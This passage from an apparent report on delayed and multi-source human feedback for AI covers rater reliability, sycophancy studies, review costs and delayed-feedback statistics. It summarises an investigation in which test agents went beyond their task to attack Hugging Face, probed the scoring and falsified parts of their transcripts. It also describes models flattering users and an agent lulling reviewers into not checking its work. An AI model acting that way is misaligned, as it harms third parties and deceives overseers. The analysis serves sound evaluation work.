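A single rater's reliability was 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction, and averaging about five raters raised it to 0.69. For how human the recommender seemed, reliability rose from 0.12 to 0.41. Reaching 0.75, which the researchers count as good, would take an estimated seven raters for accuracy and 22 for humanness.

These figures measure how far outsiders agree with one another, not whether they agree with the user. The conversations were also between two people, although the raters judged one of them as if that person were a recommendation system. Müller and colleagues also found a strong halo effect, in which raters who liked a conversation tended to score it highly on most of the 18 qualities, from trust to ease of use. A form with 18 questions may therefore collect far fewer than 18 separate judgments.

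### Experts and lay readers

Experts' main advantage is that they can recognise mistakes a satisfied user would miss. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, asked six clinicians to rate the quality and empathy of replies to 59 patient messages, and 30 lay volunteers to rate their satisfaction. On a five-point scale, the volunteers gave AI replies 3.96 and clinicians' replies 3.05. The volunteers were most satisfied with the AI's cardiology answers, whereas the six clinicians rated its endocrinology answers highest.

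Kim and colleagues conclude that satisfaction with a reply doesn't always match its quality, but this comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. The volunteers' satisfaction scores were 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, a difference smaller than the margin of error on either score. The volunteers were also not the patients who had written the messages, and the AI's replies were nearly six times as long as the clinicians'.

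Experts can judge more if they have some of the user's context. In *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent*, three clinicians graded 85 exchanges between patients and a chatbot, with a summary of each patient's health record to refer to. They gave the chatbot 2.9 out of 3 for correctness and 2.3 out of 3 for adapting its answers to the patient. Without the summaries, they would have had little basis for judging how well it adapted its answers.

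Reviewers' preferences can depend on the question asked as well as on who the reviewers are. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, to rank replies to posts about self-discipline. In one experiment, 49 of them compared edited versions of human and AI advice. They most often chose a Reddit user's comment polished by an AI as the best overall, but favoured polished advice from GPT-4o when asked which would help most over several months.

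The same people read the same texts, so changing the question was enough to change the ranking. If a company asks users whether they liked a reply but asks experts whether it will help, it can't tell how much of the difference between their answers comes from expertise. The answers about the coming months were also predictions (foresight feedback), since nobody had followed the advice.

### When the user is one side of a quarrel

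Users are likely to be poor judges of advice about their own conflicts because they usually want to hear that they were right, and the other person isn't there to disagree.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight language models' answers to 3,027 requests for personal advice with answers written by people. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90% of cases, compared with 60% for people. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side in 42% of cases on average.

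Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in a later paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 conflicts where the forum had blamed the user. The forum's members are outside reviewers, but they too had heard only one side. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum may have its own norms and biases, though they got similar results with paid online raters.

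They ran three experiments to see how people respond to such flattery. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they discussed a real past conflict with an approving or disapproving chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower scores were with approval than with disapproval, on seven-point scales.

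| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants who received approval trusted the adviser more and were more willing to return to it. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply made them rate it lower but didn't reduce its influence on them.

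The experiments had no neutral adviser, however. In the live chats, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, in an earlier version with the same title). Nobody knew who had been at fault in these conflicts, and a chatbot that condemns everyone is also a poor adviser. The difference of 0.46 points therefore measures how much people prefer approval to condemnation. They might rate a fair reply almost as highly as a flattering one.

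The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation and didn't ask the other person in the conflict what happened next. Their results are good evidence that users' immediate ratings reward flattery, but don't show how much the flattery harms the other person.

One way to include the person missing from the conversation is to retell the story to the AI from that person's side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses the term "moral sycophancy" for taking the user's side, whichever side that is. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which a model is sycophantic if it finds neither person at fault when each presents their own version. *When the market asks no price* cites a result from Cheng's benchmark in which models did this in 48% of conflicts.

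Not every such case is a mistake, because sometimes neither person is to blame. But a reviewer who reads only one of the conversations can't see the contradiction, however expert she is. She needs the other person's account, or at least a plausible reconstruction of it.

### Multi-source feedback on doctors and managers

Employers and hospitals have long collected ratings from people in different positions, a practice called multi-source or 360-degree feedback. A doctor might rate herself and also receive ratings from other doctors, nurses and patients.

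Job performance ratings from different sources often agree poorly. Conway and Huffcutt's 1997 meta-analysis, *Psychometric Properties of Multisource Performance Ratings*, found average correlations of 0.34 between supervisor and peer ratings, 0.22 between supervisor and self-ratings, and 0.19 between peer and self-ratings.

Inconsistent ratings can't correlate strongly with anything, so a low correlation between supervisors' and peers' ratings doesn't necessarily mean that they see different things. Conway and Huffcutt found an average reliability of 0.50 for one supervisor and 0.37 for one peer. With those figures, the highest expected correlation is √(0.50 × 0.37), or 0.43, even if both groups judge exactly the same qualities. The observed 0.34 is 79% of that, so most of the apparent disagreement is noise. If users' and experts' ratings of an AI have a low correlation, a company can use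 the same calculation to check whether inconsistent ratings explain it before concluding that the two groups want different things.

Overeem, Wollersheim and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of physicians' professional performance*, studied 146 doctors in 26 Dutch hospitals. Ratings by peers, co-workers and patients correlated with one another, but not with the doctors' ratings of themselves. A reliability of 0.70 required five peers, five co-workers or 11 patients. By the formula above, one peer's rating has a reliability of about 0.32 and one patient's about 0.18. Each patient sees the doctor only briefly, and in a different situation from other patients.

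Other medical studies show that useful ratings are hard to collect. According to *Assessing anaesthesiology and intensive care specialty physicians*, 64 trainees in Italy each received ratings from about nine medical colleagues and eight co-workers, but only 31 returned any patient questionnaires. Colleagues and co-workers gave average scores above 4 out of 5 on every question, which made it hard to distinguish good trainees from excellent ones.

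Al Alawi, Al Ansari and colleagues (2013), in *Multisource feedback to assess pediatric practice*, reviewed six studies of children's doctors. Five of the studies reported how consistent the answers on a form were with one another, and all five found scores of 0.95 or more out of 1. Such high consistency is not necessarily reassuring, because a halo effect, in which a reviewer's overall impression of a doctor shapes every answer, would produce the same result.

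Multisource feedback seems to improve performance only slightly. Smither, London and Reilly's 2005 meta-analysis, *Does Performance Improve Following Multisource Feedback?*, combined 24 studies that followed people over time. Ratings from supervisors and subordinates rose by about 0.15 standard deviations, and ratings from peers by 0.05. Ratings can also rise because raters become more generous, so even these small gains may not reflect better performance.

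We can infer little about AI from this last result. A manager has to accept criticism and decide to change, so poor feedback may have no effect on her. Training changes a model whether or not the criticism is right, which means poor feedback can make the model worse.

The need for several raters in each role carries over to AI, as does the difficulty of hearing from affected people. The specific numbers for doctors don't carry over, because 11 patients can rate one doctor after 11 separate appointments, while a single AI action may affect only one person. A developer can pool ratings from many actions to judge a model overall, but the pooled ratings won't show which actions were good, which is the information needed for training. Doctors' self-ratings also suggest, though only by analogy, that an agent's account of its own work shouldn't count as another independent review.

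### An outside review of agents' records

After a serious incident, a developer may ask an outside organisation to examine what its agents did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days.

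METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined an attack, often after recognising that it was outside their assigned task. The investigators also evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. A later reviewer therefore can't assume that an agent's record is accurate, even when it looks complete.

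The review also changed the explanation of the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI initially reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, but METR concluded that their main aim was to find out how the test was scored. The difference matters for training because hiding the solutions better would not have removed that aim. A rating of the finished task could not have revealed this aim, since the evidence was in the agents' messages and written reasoning.

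METR's staff had the expertise but lacked some of the context. They thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice, first to answer questions about the data and then to provide a fuller set of transcripts.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that one of the models responsible for the misconduct had helped to analyse it. This is a serious weakness if models might cover for one another. More human readers would only partly solve it because there is so much material.

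METR's independence had limits too. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says it disclosed any removals important to its conclusions. It also admits that it considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

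Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day. METR hadn't seen it beforehand and didn't check its claims. Readers can therefore compare two accounts, but both rely largely on records that OpenAI held. According to The Decoder, in the week after OpenAI first reported the attack, METR had already urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation.

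### Could outsiders override what users want?

Giving experts and affected people more influence could make an AI less useful to the person using it. Some users want sympathy rather than a plan, and they are entitled to it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds in three sets of human preferences that people modestly favour replies that validate the user, often most strongly where agreement is appropriate. A reviewer who marked down all validation would penalise many good answers.

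Kumar and colleagues' work gives the objection some support. When they asked 148 students to choose a chatbot for personal advice, only a minority chose one that acted as a coach. In their editing experiment, advice revised with expert guidance seemed less flattering, but raters didn't consistently prefer it. Length may partly explain this, because Reddit comments polished by an AI averaged 317 words without expert guidance and 120 with it.

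One option is to keep separate scores and ask each reviewer only about what she can judge. The user can say whether the answer served her aims, the expert whether it was correct, and the affected person whether and how it harmed her. This also reduces the halo effect, since no reviewer gives all the scores. But training requires choosing between two answers, so the developer still has to decide how to choose when the scores conflict.

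A second reply is to let outsiders veto harmful actions but leave every other choice to the user. This protects a user who wants sympathy, provided that "harm" doesn't just mean that somebody is unhappy. If an AI helps a tenant write a justified complaint, her landlord is an affected person and may well object, but he shouldn't be able to block it. He should have a say if the complaint contains false accusations. A veto also depends on the reviewer's ability to recognise harm. When a language model vetoed conversations in the training experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot still learned subtler forms of manipulation.

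The third is to combine the scores using weights everyone agreed on in advance. Suppose an AI could give either a flattering or a fair reply to someone who has quarrelled with a friend, and reviewers score both replies from 0 to 1. The scores are invented.

| | User | Expert | Friend | Total with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Total with weights of 80%, 10% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering reply | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
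| Fair reply | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The fair reply wins with the first set of weights and loses with the second, so a company that chose the weights after seeing the scores could pick the winner. OpenAI faced a similar choice before the GPT-4o update, when its expert testers were uneasy but its users were pleased, and it had no rule that gave the testers' concerns a fixed weight.

If a company puts all its reviews into one average, it weights each group by the number of reviews that group submits, even if it never chose those weights. With 1,000 user ratings, 20 expert reviews and five complaints, users have nearly 98% of the influence. To avoid this, the company can average the ratings within each group first and then apply the agreed weights.

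When reviewers are all estimating the same fact, such as whether a medicine is safe for a patient, a company can measure each reviewer's reliability and give more weight to the more reliable ones. When reviewers differ in what they value, the company has to choose the weights itself, and it should publish them so that users and affected people can challenge them.

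## What later review costs and how to learn from late feedback

A company has to pay for its reviewers' scores and wait for them before it can weigh them. A thumbs up costs almost nothing, but a review a month later requires a qualified person, the relevant records, and someone to find out what happened in the meantime.

### The price of a review

On 5 December 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median of $50 an hour for work that trains or evaluates AI models, based on 3,262 advertised rates. Typical rates ran from $35 to $150. In law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found one platform offering US residents $300 an hour and another offering $24 for the same kind of work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a rate of $400 for attorneys. These are advertised rates,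 and a developer hiring through a platform presumably also pays the platform's fee.

Ten dollars buys 12 minutes of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour, but only 90 seconds at $400 an hour. Ninety seconds might be enough to check one clause of a contract, but not 140 rows of a payroll file.

Preparing a case can cost more than judging it. Before an accountant can review the payroll edit, someone has to collect the manager's instruction, the file before and after the edit, the contracts, the agent's log and the record of payments. If that takes 48 minutes at $50 an hour, the company has spent $40 before the review starts. The work is much cheaper if software saves these records when the agent makes the edit.

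Getting the same reviewer twice is also hard when companies hire by the project. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a writer who took a job through Mercor, a company that sells training data. The project stopped without warning two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. A company that wants a second opinion from the same reviewer a month later has to arrange it in advance.

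### Missing answers and private records

Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid their participants but got a second rating for only 39% of conversations. Suppose a company asks 100 managers about one payroll edit each a month later, 39 reply, and four of them report a fault. The fault rate among the replies is about 10%, but the other 61 edits could all be fine or all be faulty, so the total number of faults could be anywhere from four to 65.

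Sending everyone another reminder may bring in only the people who were already nearly willing to answer. The company would do better to spend the money on a random sample of the silent managers, say 15 of the 61, and phone them until nearly all have replied. If three of the 15 report a fault, the company can estimate about 12 faults among the 61, or 16 in all.

Late review also requires a company to keep records it could otherwise delete, at least until the review is finished, which increases the risk of a leak. The payroll file contains everyone's wages, and checking the outcome means linking it to bank payments. The company can replace names with codes and hide columns the accountant doesn't need, but if it hides which employees work nights, she can't find the six wrong rows. Some users will refuse to take part if a stranger might read their conversations, which adds to the missing answers.

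### Faults that have not surfaced yet

Even when everyone replies, a manager may report no problem because nobody has noticed the fault yet. If 10% of an agent's actions are faulty and half the faults are noticed within 30 days, then on day 30 the company will know about faults in only 5% of actions. Dividing that 5% by 0.5, the share of faults expected to be noticed by then, gives the correct 10%.

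Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017), in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, use a version of this correction that works for actions of different ages. They developed it for online advertising, where a purchase may follow a click by weeks. Applied to faults, it is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{faults found so far}}{\sum_i \tau(\text{age}_i)}$$

where τ is the share of faults that should have surfaced by a given age. Suppose that 600 edits are 30 days old and 400 are ten days old, and that τ is 50% and 20% for those ages. The sum is 300 + 80 = 380. If the company has found 38 faults, the estimated rate is 10%, although the raw rate is 3.8%.

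Vernade and colleagues point out that leaving out each action until its verdict arrives fails in advertising, because a purchase sends a signal but the absence of a purchase never does. Every case with a signal is therefore a success. Similarly, a payroll office that hears mostly about faulty edits would conclude that nearly all its edits were faulty if it counted only the ones it had heard about.

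Early estimates are unbiased if τ is right, but imprecise. With 1,000 edits and a true fault rate of 10%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points when half the faults have surfaced and about 4.5 points when only 5% have.

The more serious weakness is that Vernade and colleagues assume that τ is known, for example from past records, and that it is the same for every action. Suppose a new agent makes as many mistakes as the old one, but only a quarter of them surface within 30 days. Dividing by one half then gives a fault rate of 5%, and the new agent looks twice as good. Training on that figure would reward an agent for making mistakes that people are slow to notice. To prevent this, the company needs to audit some edits thoroughly whether or not anyone has complained.

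Correcting the average also doesn't show which actions were faulty. On day 30, 950 of 1,000 edits have no known fault, but 50 of those are faulty. If the company labels all 950 as good, it trains the agent to repeat the 50 mistakes. *TWICE* (2026) describes a common remedy in advertising, which is to treat recent clicks without a purchase as undecided rather than failed.

Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, divide the waiting period into windows so that a model can learn from recent cases without guessing how they will end. A separate part of the model predicts *h_b*, the chance that the event happens in window *b* if it hasn't happened before. A case without the event helps to train each part only after that window has passed. The chance that the event happens at all is

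$$P = 1 - \prod_{b}(1 - h_b)$$

For a payroll edit, the chance that a fault surfaces might be 4% by the first payday, 3% between the first and second, and 3.5% over the rest of the year, or about 10% in total. An edit can help train the first part of the model as soon as the first payday has passed. In tests on advertising data, this method predicted purchases about as well as an advanced correction for delay and better than standard models that waited for complete labels. However, two accountants may disagree about whether a payroll edit was faulty, a problem that the purchase data didn't have.

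### How much delay slows learning

Mathematicians study how much late feedback hurts a learner with *bandit* problems, named after slot machines. The learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only that option's result. Its *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always choosing the best single option.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that the harm from delay depends on how many verdicts are still outstanding. In a stochastic problem, where each option has a fixed chance of success, delay adds a limited amount of regret. In an adversarial problem, where results can change in any way, delay multiplies the paper's bound on regret.

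In the stochastic case, suppose a company is trying out two versions of its payroll agent, and one has a fault rate 4 percentage points higher than the other. Together they make 20 edits a day, and verdicts take 30 days. The company has no reason to prefer either version during the first month, so about 300 of the 600 edits go to the worse one, which causes about 12 extra faults. With 200 edits a day, the same delay would cause about 120. After the first month, verdicts arrive steadily and the extra loss from the delay doesn't keep growing.

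For adversarial problems, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of a learner, each of which waits for its own verdict before it chooses again. If up to *G* verdicts are outstanding, this takes *G* + 1 copies, and each copy learns from only a fraction of the *n* choices. If the regret without delay is at most *f*(*n*), the regret with delay is at most

$$(G+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{n}{G+1}\right)$$

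Usually *f* grows with the square root of *n*, so the bound increases by a factor of √(*G* + 1), which is 10 when 99 verdicts are outstanding.

Later researchers reduced this penalty for bandits. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives the best possible adversarial regret as of order √(*KT*) + √*D*, where *K* is the number of options, *T* the number of rounds and *D* the sum of all the delays. With 10 options, 10,000 rounds and a constant delay of 100 rounds, that is about 1,300, compared with about 3,200 under the older multiplying bound and 316 with no delay (ignoring constant factors). Their algorithm comes close to the best possible result in both kinds of problem without being told which kind it faces.

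All these results assume the options stay the same while the learner waits. But AI developers keep changing their models, so a verdict may concern a version nobody uses any more. Tejera Vicente and colleagues describe the same problem in advertising, where the choice is between recent but incomplete labels and complete but outdated ones.

An old verdict still has some value if the company saved the request and the files. The company can give them to the new agent in a test copy of the payroll system and check whether the six night-shift rows come out right. But if the new agent does something different, the old outcome won't show how that would have worked out, so the company would have to wait again or simulate the result.

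### Late feedback that the agent treats as immediate

Late ratings can slow an agent's learning and can also lead it to connect a rating to the wrong action. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested this with agents that learned to cross a small maze. A program simulated a human observer, giving +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. In the delayed version, 30% of the ratings arrived immediately, 60% came one step late and 10% came two steps late. An agent that applied every rating to its latest action would assign 70% of them to the wrong action.

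Adding the ratings to the maze's own reward helped the agent learn when there was no delay, but with the delay the agent did about as well as one that received no ratings. The paper also warns that ignoring delay can make human feedback have "totally 'negative' effects", though in this maze the delay removed the benefit without clearly causing harm.

Arakawa and colleagues' method applied each rating to several recent actions. It predicted human approval and the maze's reward separately, and gradually relied less on predicted approval. It did best overall, even though it wrongly assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. A rough estimate of the delay was enough in this setting, where no rating was more than two steps late.

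In an office, reviewers may rate an action a month after it happens, with thousands of other actions in between. The simplest way to match each rating to its edit is to give every edit an ID and include it in the later survey. This prevents the software from mixing up the edits, but a reviewer can still blame the wrong agent for a problem.

### Early signs of a late outcome

If some early event reliably predicts the outcome, a company can learn from it without waiting. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues formalised this idea in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). They combine several short-term results into a prediction of the long-term one, using past cases where both are known. They then estimate the effect of a new policy from the change in that prediction. In a Californian job-training programme, employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the effect on employment over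 nine years.

The main assumption is that, once the short-term results are known, the long-term result does not depend on which policy produced them. In the job-training case, people with the same early employment record must have the same later prospects on average, whether or not they took part in the programme.

Recommender systems use a similar approach. In *Impatient Bandits* (2023), Thomas McDonald, Lucas Maystre and colleagues wanted to find podcasts that listeners would return to over two months. Their system predicted this from the first days of listening and updated the prediction as more days passed. It did better than systems designed only for short-term listening and systems that waited the full two months. Tejera Vicente and colleagues use early signals more cautiously. They train a model to predict both rare purchases and common events, such as early engagement with a website.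 The common events help the model learn to predict purchases, which remain the goal.

However, optimising for an early sign can make it useless. Suppose a payroll office finds that managers leave 80% of its agent's edits alone for three days, and that 95% of those edits are correct. Managers change something in the other 20%, of which only 60% were correct, so the agent gets 88% of all its edits right. The office then trains the agent to make edits that managers leave alone, and the share left alone rises to 95%.

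If the old relationship still held, 93% of edits would now be correct (0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60%). But the agent may only have learned to write summaries so reassuring that managers stop checking. In that case, the share of correct edits is still 88%, and the apparent five-point gain is false. Athey and colleagues' assumption would then fail, because an edit that a manager leaves alone would be less likely to be correct than it was under the old agent.

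The office can't detect this from the early sign alone. It needs late reviews of a random sample of the new agent's edits after every round of training, because each round could change the agent in a way that breaks the relationship.

### One reviewer or five?

A company with a fixed budget can review many cases once or fewer cases several times. Suppose it wants to know the agent's average quality. Preparing a case costs *f* and each review costs *c*. True quality varies between cases with variance σ_b², and reviewers of the same case vary around its true quality with variance σ_r². With *n* cases and *m* reviewers for each, the variance of the estimated average is

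$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{m}\right)$$

A budget *B* buys *n* = *B*/(*f* + *cm*) cases. Substituting this and finding the minimum gives

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2 \, f}{\sigma_b^2 \, c}}$$

The best number of reviewers is √4, or 2, if the two variances are equal, preparation costs $40, and a review costs $10. The table compares ways to spend $12,000, with both variances set to 1.

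| Reviewers per case | Cost per case | Cases | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 240 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | $60 | 200 | 0.0075 |
| 5 | $90 | 133 | 0.0090 |

Choosing one reviewer or five instead of two makes only a modest difference here. The cost of preparation matters more. If preparation were free, the same money would buy 1,200 cases with one reviewer each, for a variance of 0.0017, or 240 cases with five each, for a variance of 0.005. If it cost $360 per case, the best number of reviewers would rise to six, because once a company has paid to reconstruct what happened, another opinion on the same records costs much less than reconstructing a new case.

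The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. Shared errors reduce the effective number of reviewers. If half the reviewers' variance in the $40 example came from errors they all shared on a given case, one reviewer per case would be slightly better than two.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, recommend a single label per case for a different purpose, finding out which of two AI classifiers is more accurate. Each label is yes or no and is correct with probability *q*, which is above 50%. They prove that, with a large enough budget, labeling many cases once is better than taking a majority vote on fewer cases. A numerical search over more than four billion combinations of settings found no exception for smaller budgets.

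A simplified version of the argument compares labeling each case once with labeling it three times. A majority vote of three makes the labels more accurate, which enlarges the expected gap between the two classifiers' scores by a factor of 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*). This factor is 1.32 when *q* is 80% and never exceeds 1.5. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many cases reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so the extra cases are always worth more.

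Dorner and Hardt name exceptions to their advice that matter for late review. The advice may not hold when the cases themselves are expensive, as they are when someone has to reconstruct them. It also may not hold when a company wants to know exactly how often an AI fails, rather than which of two AIs fails less. It can also be wrong if labelling errors tend to favour the worse system. A persuasive but inaccurate chatbot could cause such errors.

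Some work from 2026 recommends far more raters. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest number of ratings that could reliably distinguish two models. In every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one measure, and the designs that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than 10 raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026), two of the same researchers, explain that the choice between more items and more raters per item depends on the purpose. Adding items is generally better for checking whether a model matches the majority's answer, but a company that wants to check whether it reflects the range of people's opinions needs more raters per item, because a single rating can't show whether people disagree.

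The division has exceptions. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty et al., 2026) found that one rater per comment was enough to compare models' accuracy on toxic social media comments. On a set of 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety, the test of accuracy that needed the fewest total ratings used 40 raters per conversation. Studies also need more ratings when they account for each rater's habits, because a strict rater is strict about every comment. For the toxic comments, the number needed rose from 500 to 2,500.

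*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much each additional label helps to predict the other raters' answers in three collections of conversations labelled for emotion. The second additional label improved the prediction only about a third as much as the first. In all 15 budgets tested, spreading the budget over more items was better than concentrating it on fewer. The payroll office should therefore use one or two accountants per edit to estimate its agent's error rate. It would need a larger panel to learn how people's opinions vary on, say, when the agent should interrupt a manager with a question.

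### Immediate ratings on every case, late reviews on a sample

A company doesn't have to choose between cheap ratings and good ones. It can collect an immediate rating for every action, choose some actions at random for late review, and use the difference between the two ratings to correct the overall average:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{immediate average, all cases} + \text{average of (late} - \text{immediate), sample}$$

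Suppose managers rate 2,000 payroll edits immediately, and their ratings average 4.4 out of 5. A random sample of 200 edits is rated again later. In that sample, the immediate ratings average 4.3 and the late ratings average 3.6, a drop of 0.7. Subtracting this drop from 4.4 gives an estimated late average of 3.7 for all 2,000 edits. The sample's late ratings alone would give an estimate of 3.6, but the sampled edits seem to have been slightly worse than usual, since managers first rated them 4.3 on average rather than 4.4.

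The method works only if the company picks the sample at random or knows each case's chance of selection. If it used complaints instead, the difference would be much larger than 0.7, and the corrected average would be far too low.

How many late reviews this saves depends on how well the immediate ratings predict them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works this out for cheap ratings by language models and expensive ones by people, but the same mathematics applies to immediate and late ratings. If *R*² is the share of the variation in expensive ratings that the cheap ones predict, then *n* expensive ratings and *N* cheap ones are as informative as *n\** expensive ratings when

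$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{1}{N}\left[1 + \left(\frac{N}{n} - 1\right)(1-R^2)\right]$$

With an *R*² of 0.7 and 2,000 cheap ratings, the company can learn as much from 65 expensive ratings as it would from 200 expensive ratings alone. Even with unlimited cheap ratings, it would still need at least 60 expensive ones. With an *R*² of zero, it needs all 200.

Immediate ratings may predict late ones very poorly in the cases where late review matters most. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, customers' immediate ratings of the chatbot trained on such ratings had no significant relationship with how well the customers had actually done. A company in that position would save little or nothing by using immediate ratings to reduce the number of late reviews. The corrected average would still be right, but the company would have to pay for some late reviews before it knew how few it needed.

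Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, show how often to buy the expensive rating. If the cheap and expensive ratings cost *c_g* and *c_h*, the best share of cases for expensive review is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{Var}-\text{MSE}}}$$

MSE is the average squared difference between the two ratings, and Var is the variance of the expensive one. If an immediate rating costs $1, a late review costs $60, and MSE is 30% of Var, the company should send about 8% of cases for late review. When MSE gets close to Var, the cheap ratings no longer help, and the company should buy only expensive ones.

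It also helps to review some kinds of case more often than others. Kim considers two groups of 500 cases, with an *R*² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match 200 expensive ratings, the cheapest design takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. A single sampling rate for both groups would require about 101 by the same formula. The saving is small, but reviewing more of the unpredictable cases also finds more of the mistakes that immediate ratings miss.

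These methods estimate an average, but training needs a label for each case. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation (2024)* examines how to divide a training budget between good labels at $1 each and weak ones at 10 cents, using five yes-or-no language tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, buying only good ones worked best with more than $1,024, and a mixture worked best in between. The exact amounts depend on the tasks and prices, and none of the models in the experiment was learning to mislead the people who labelled its work. If an AI can mislead them, training it on more cheap labels may reinforce the wrong behaviour.

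### A schedule for the payroll agent

Suppose the payroll agent makes 2,000 edits in a quarter, and the company has $12,000 for late review. That pays for two accountants to review each of 200 edits. The company labels 40 of the edits high-risk, for example because they change many people's pay at once, and reviews all of them. It picks the other 160 at random from the remaining 1,960.

| When | Who | What they do |
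|---|---|---|
| During the edit | Software | Saves the instruction, the file before and after, the contracts, the agent's log and its version number where the agent can't change them |
| At once | Manager, for every edit | Rates the agent's report |
| Before payday | Software, for every edit | Compares each row with the saved contracts |
| Before payday | Two accountants, separately, for 200 edits | Rate the edit and estimate the chance that everyone will receive the right pay |
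| The week after payday | The same accountants | See the payments, rate the edit again and explain any change |
| The week after payday | One employee from each type of contract, for the same 200 edits | Compares her payslip with her own record of her hours |
| Day 30 | Payroll office | Estimates the fault rate, allowing for faults that have yet to surface |
| Day 90 | An accountant new to the cases | Audits 20 of the 200 edits in full and updates the estimate of how quickly faults surface |

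The accountants have about 12 minutes per edit, to divide between their two ratings. That doesn't include the managers' and employees' time or the audit on day 90. Choosing one employee from each type of contract matters because only six of the 140 people in the original example worked nights, so two employees chosen at random would include a night-shift worker about 8% of the time.

If an accountant notices the six wrong rates on Thursday, the company should correct them before anyone loses money. Friday's payments will then be right, but only because she caught the errors, so the company must still record the agent's edit as faulty. Otherwise the late ratings would credit the agent for her work.

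Each routine edit in the sample represents 12.25 routine edits, while each high-risk edit represents only itself. If the accountants find faults in four of the 40 high-risk edits and eight of the 160 routine ones, the estimate is 4 + 8 × 12.25 = 102 faulty edits, or about 5%. Dividing the 12 faulty edits by the 200 sampled would give 6%, which is too high because high-risk edits are overrepresented in the sample.

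For training, the company should treat an edit as undecided until its review date has passed, even if nobody has complained. It can use the accountants' first ratings to train the agent on whether an edit was sensible, and the later ratings to correct facts and probabilities. Before replacing the agent, it should run the saved requests from faulty edits through the new version.

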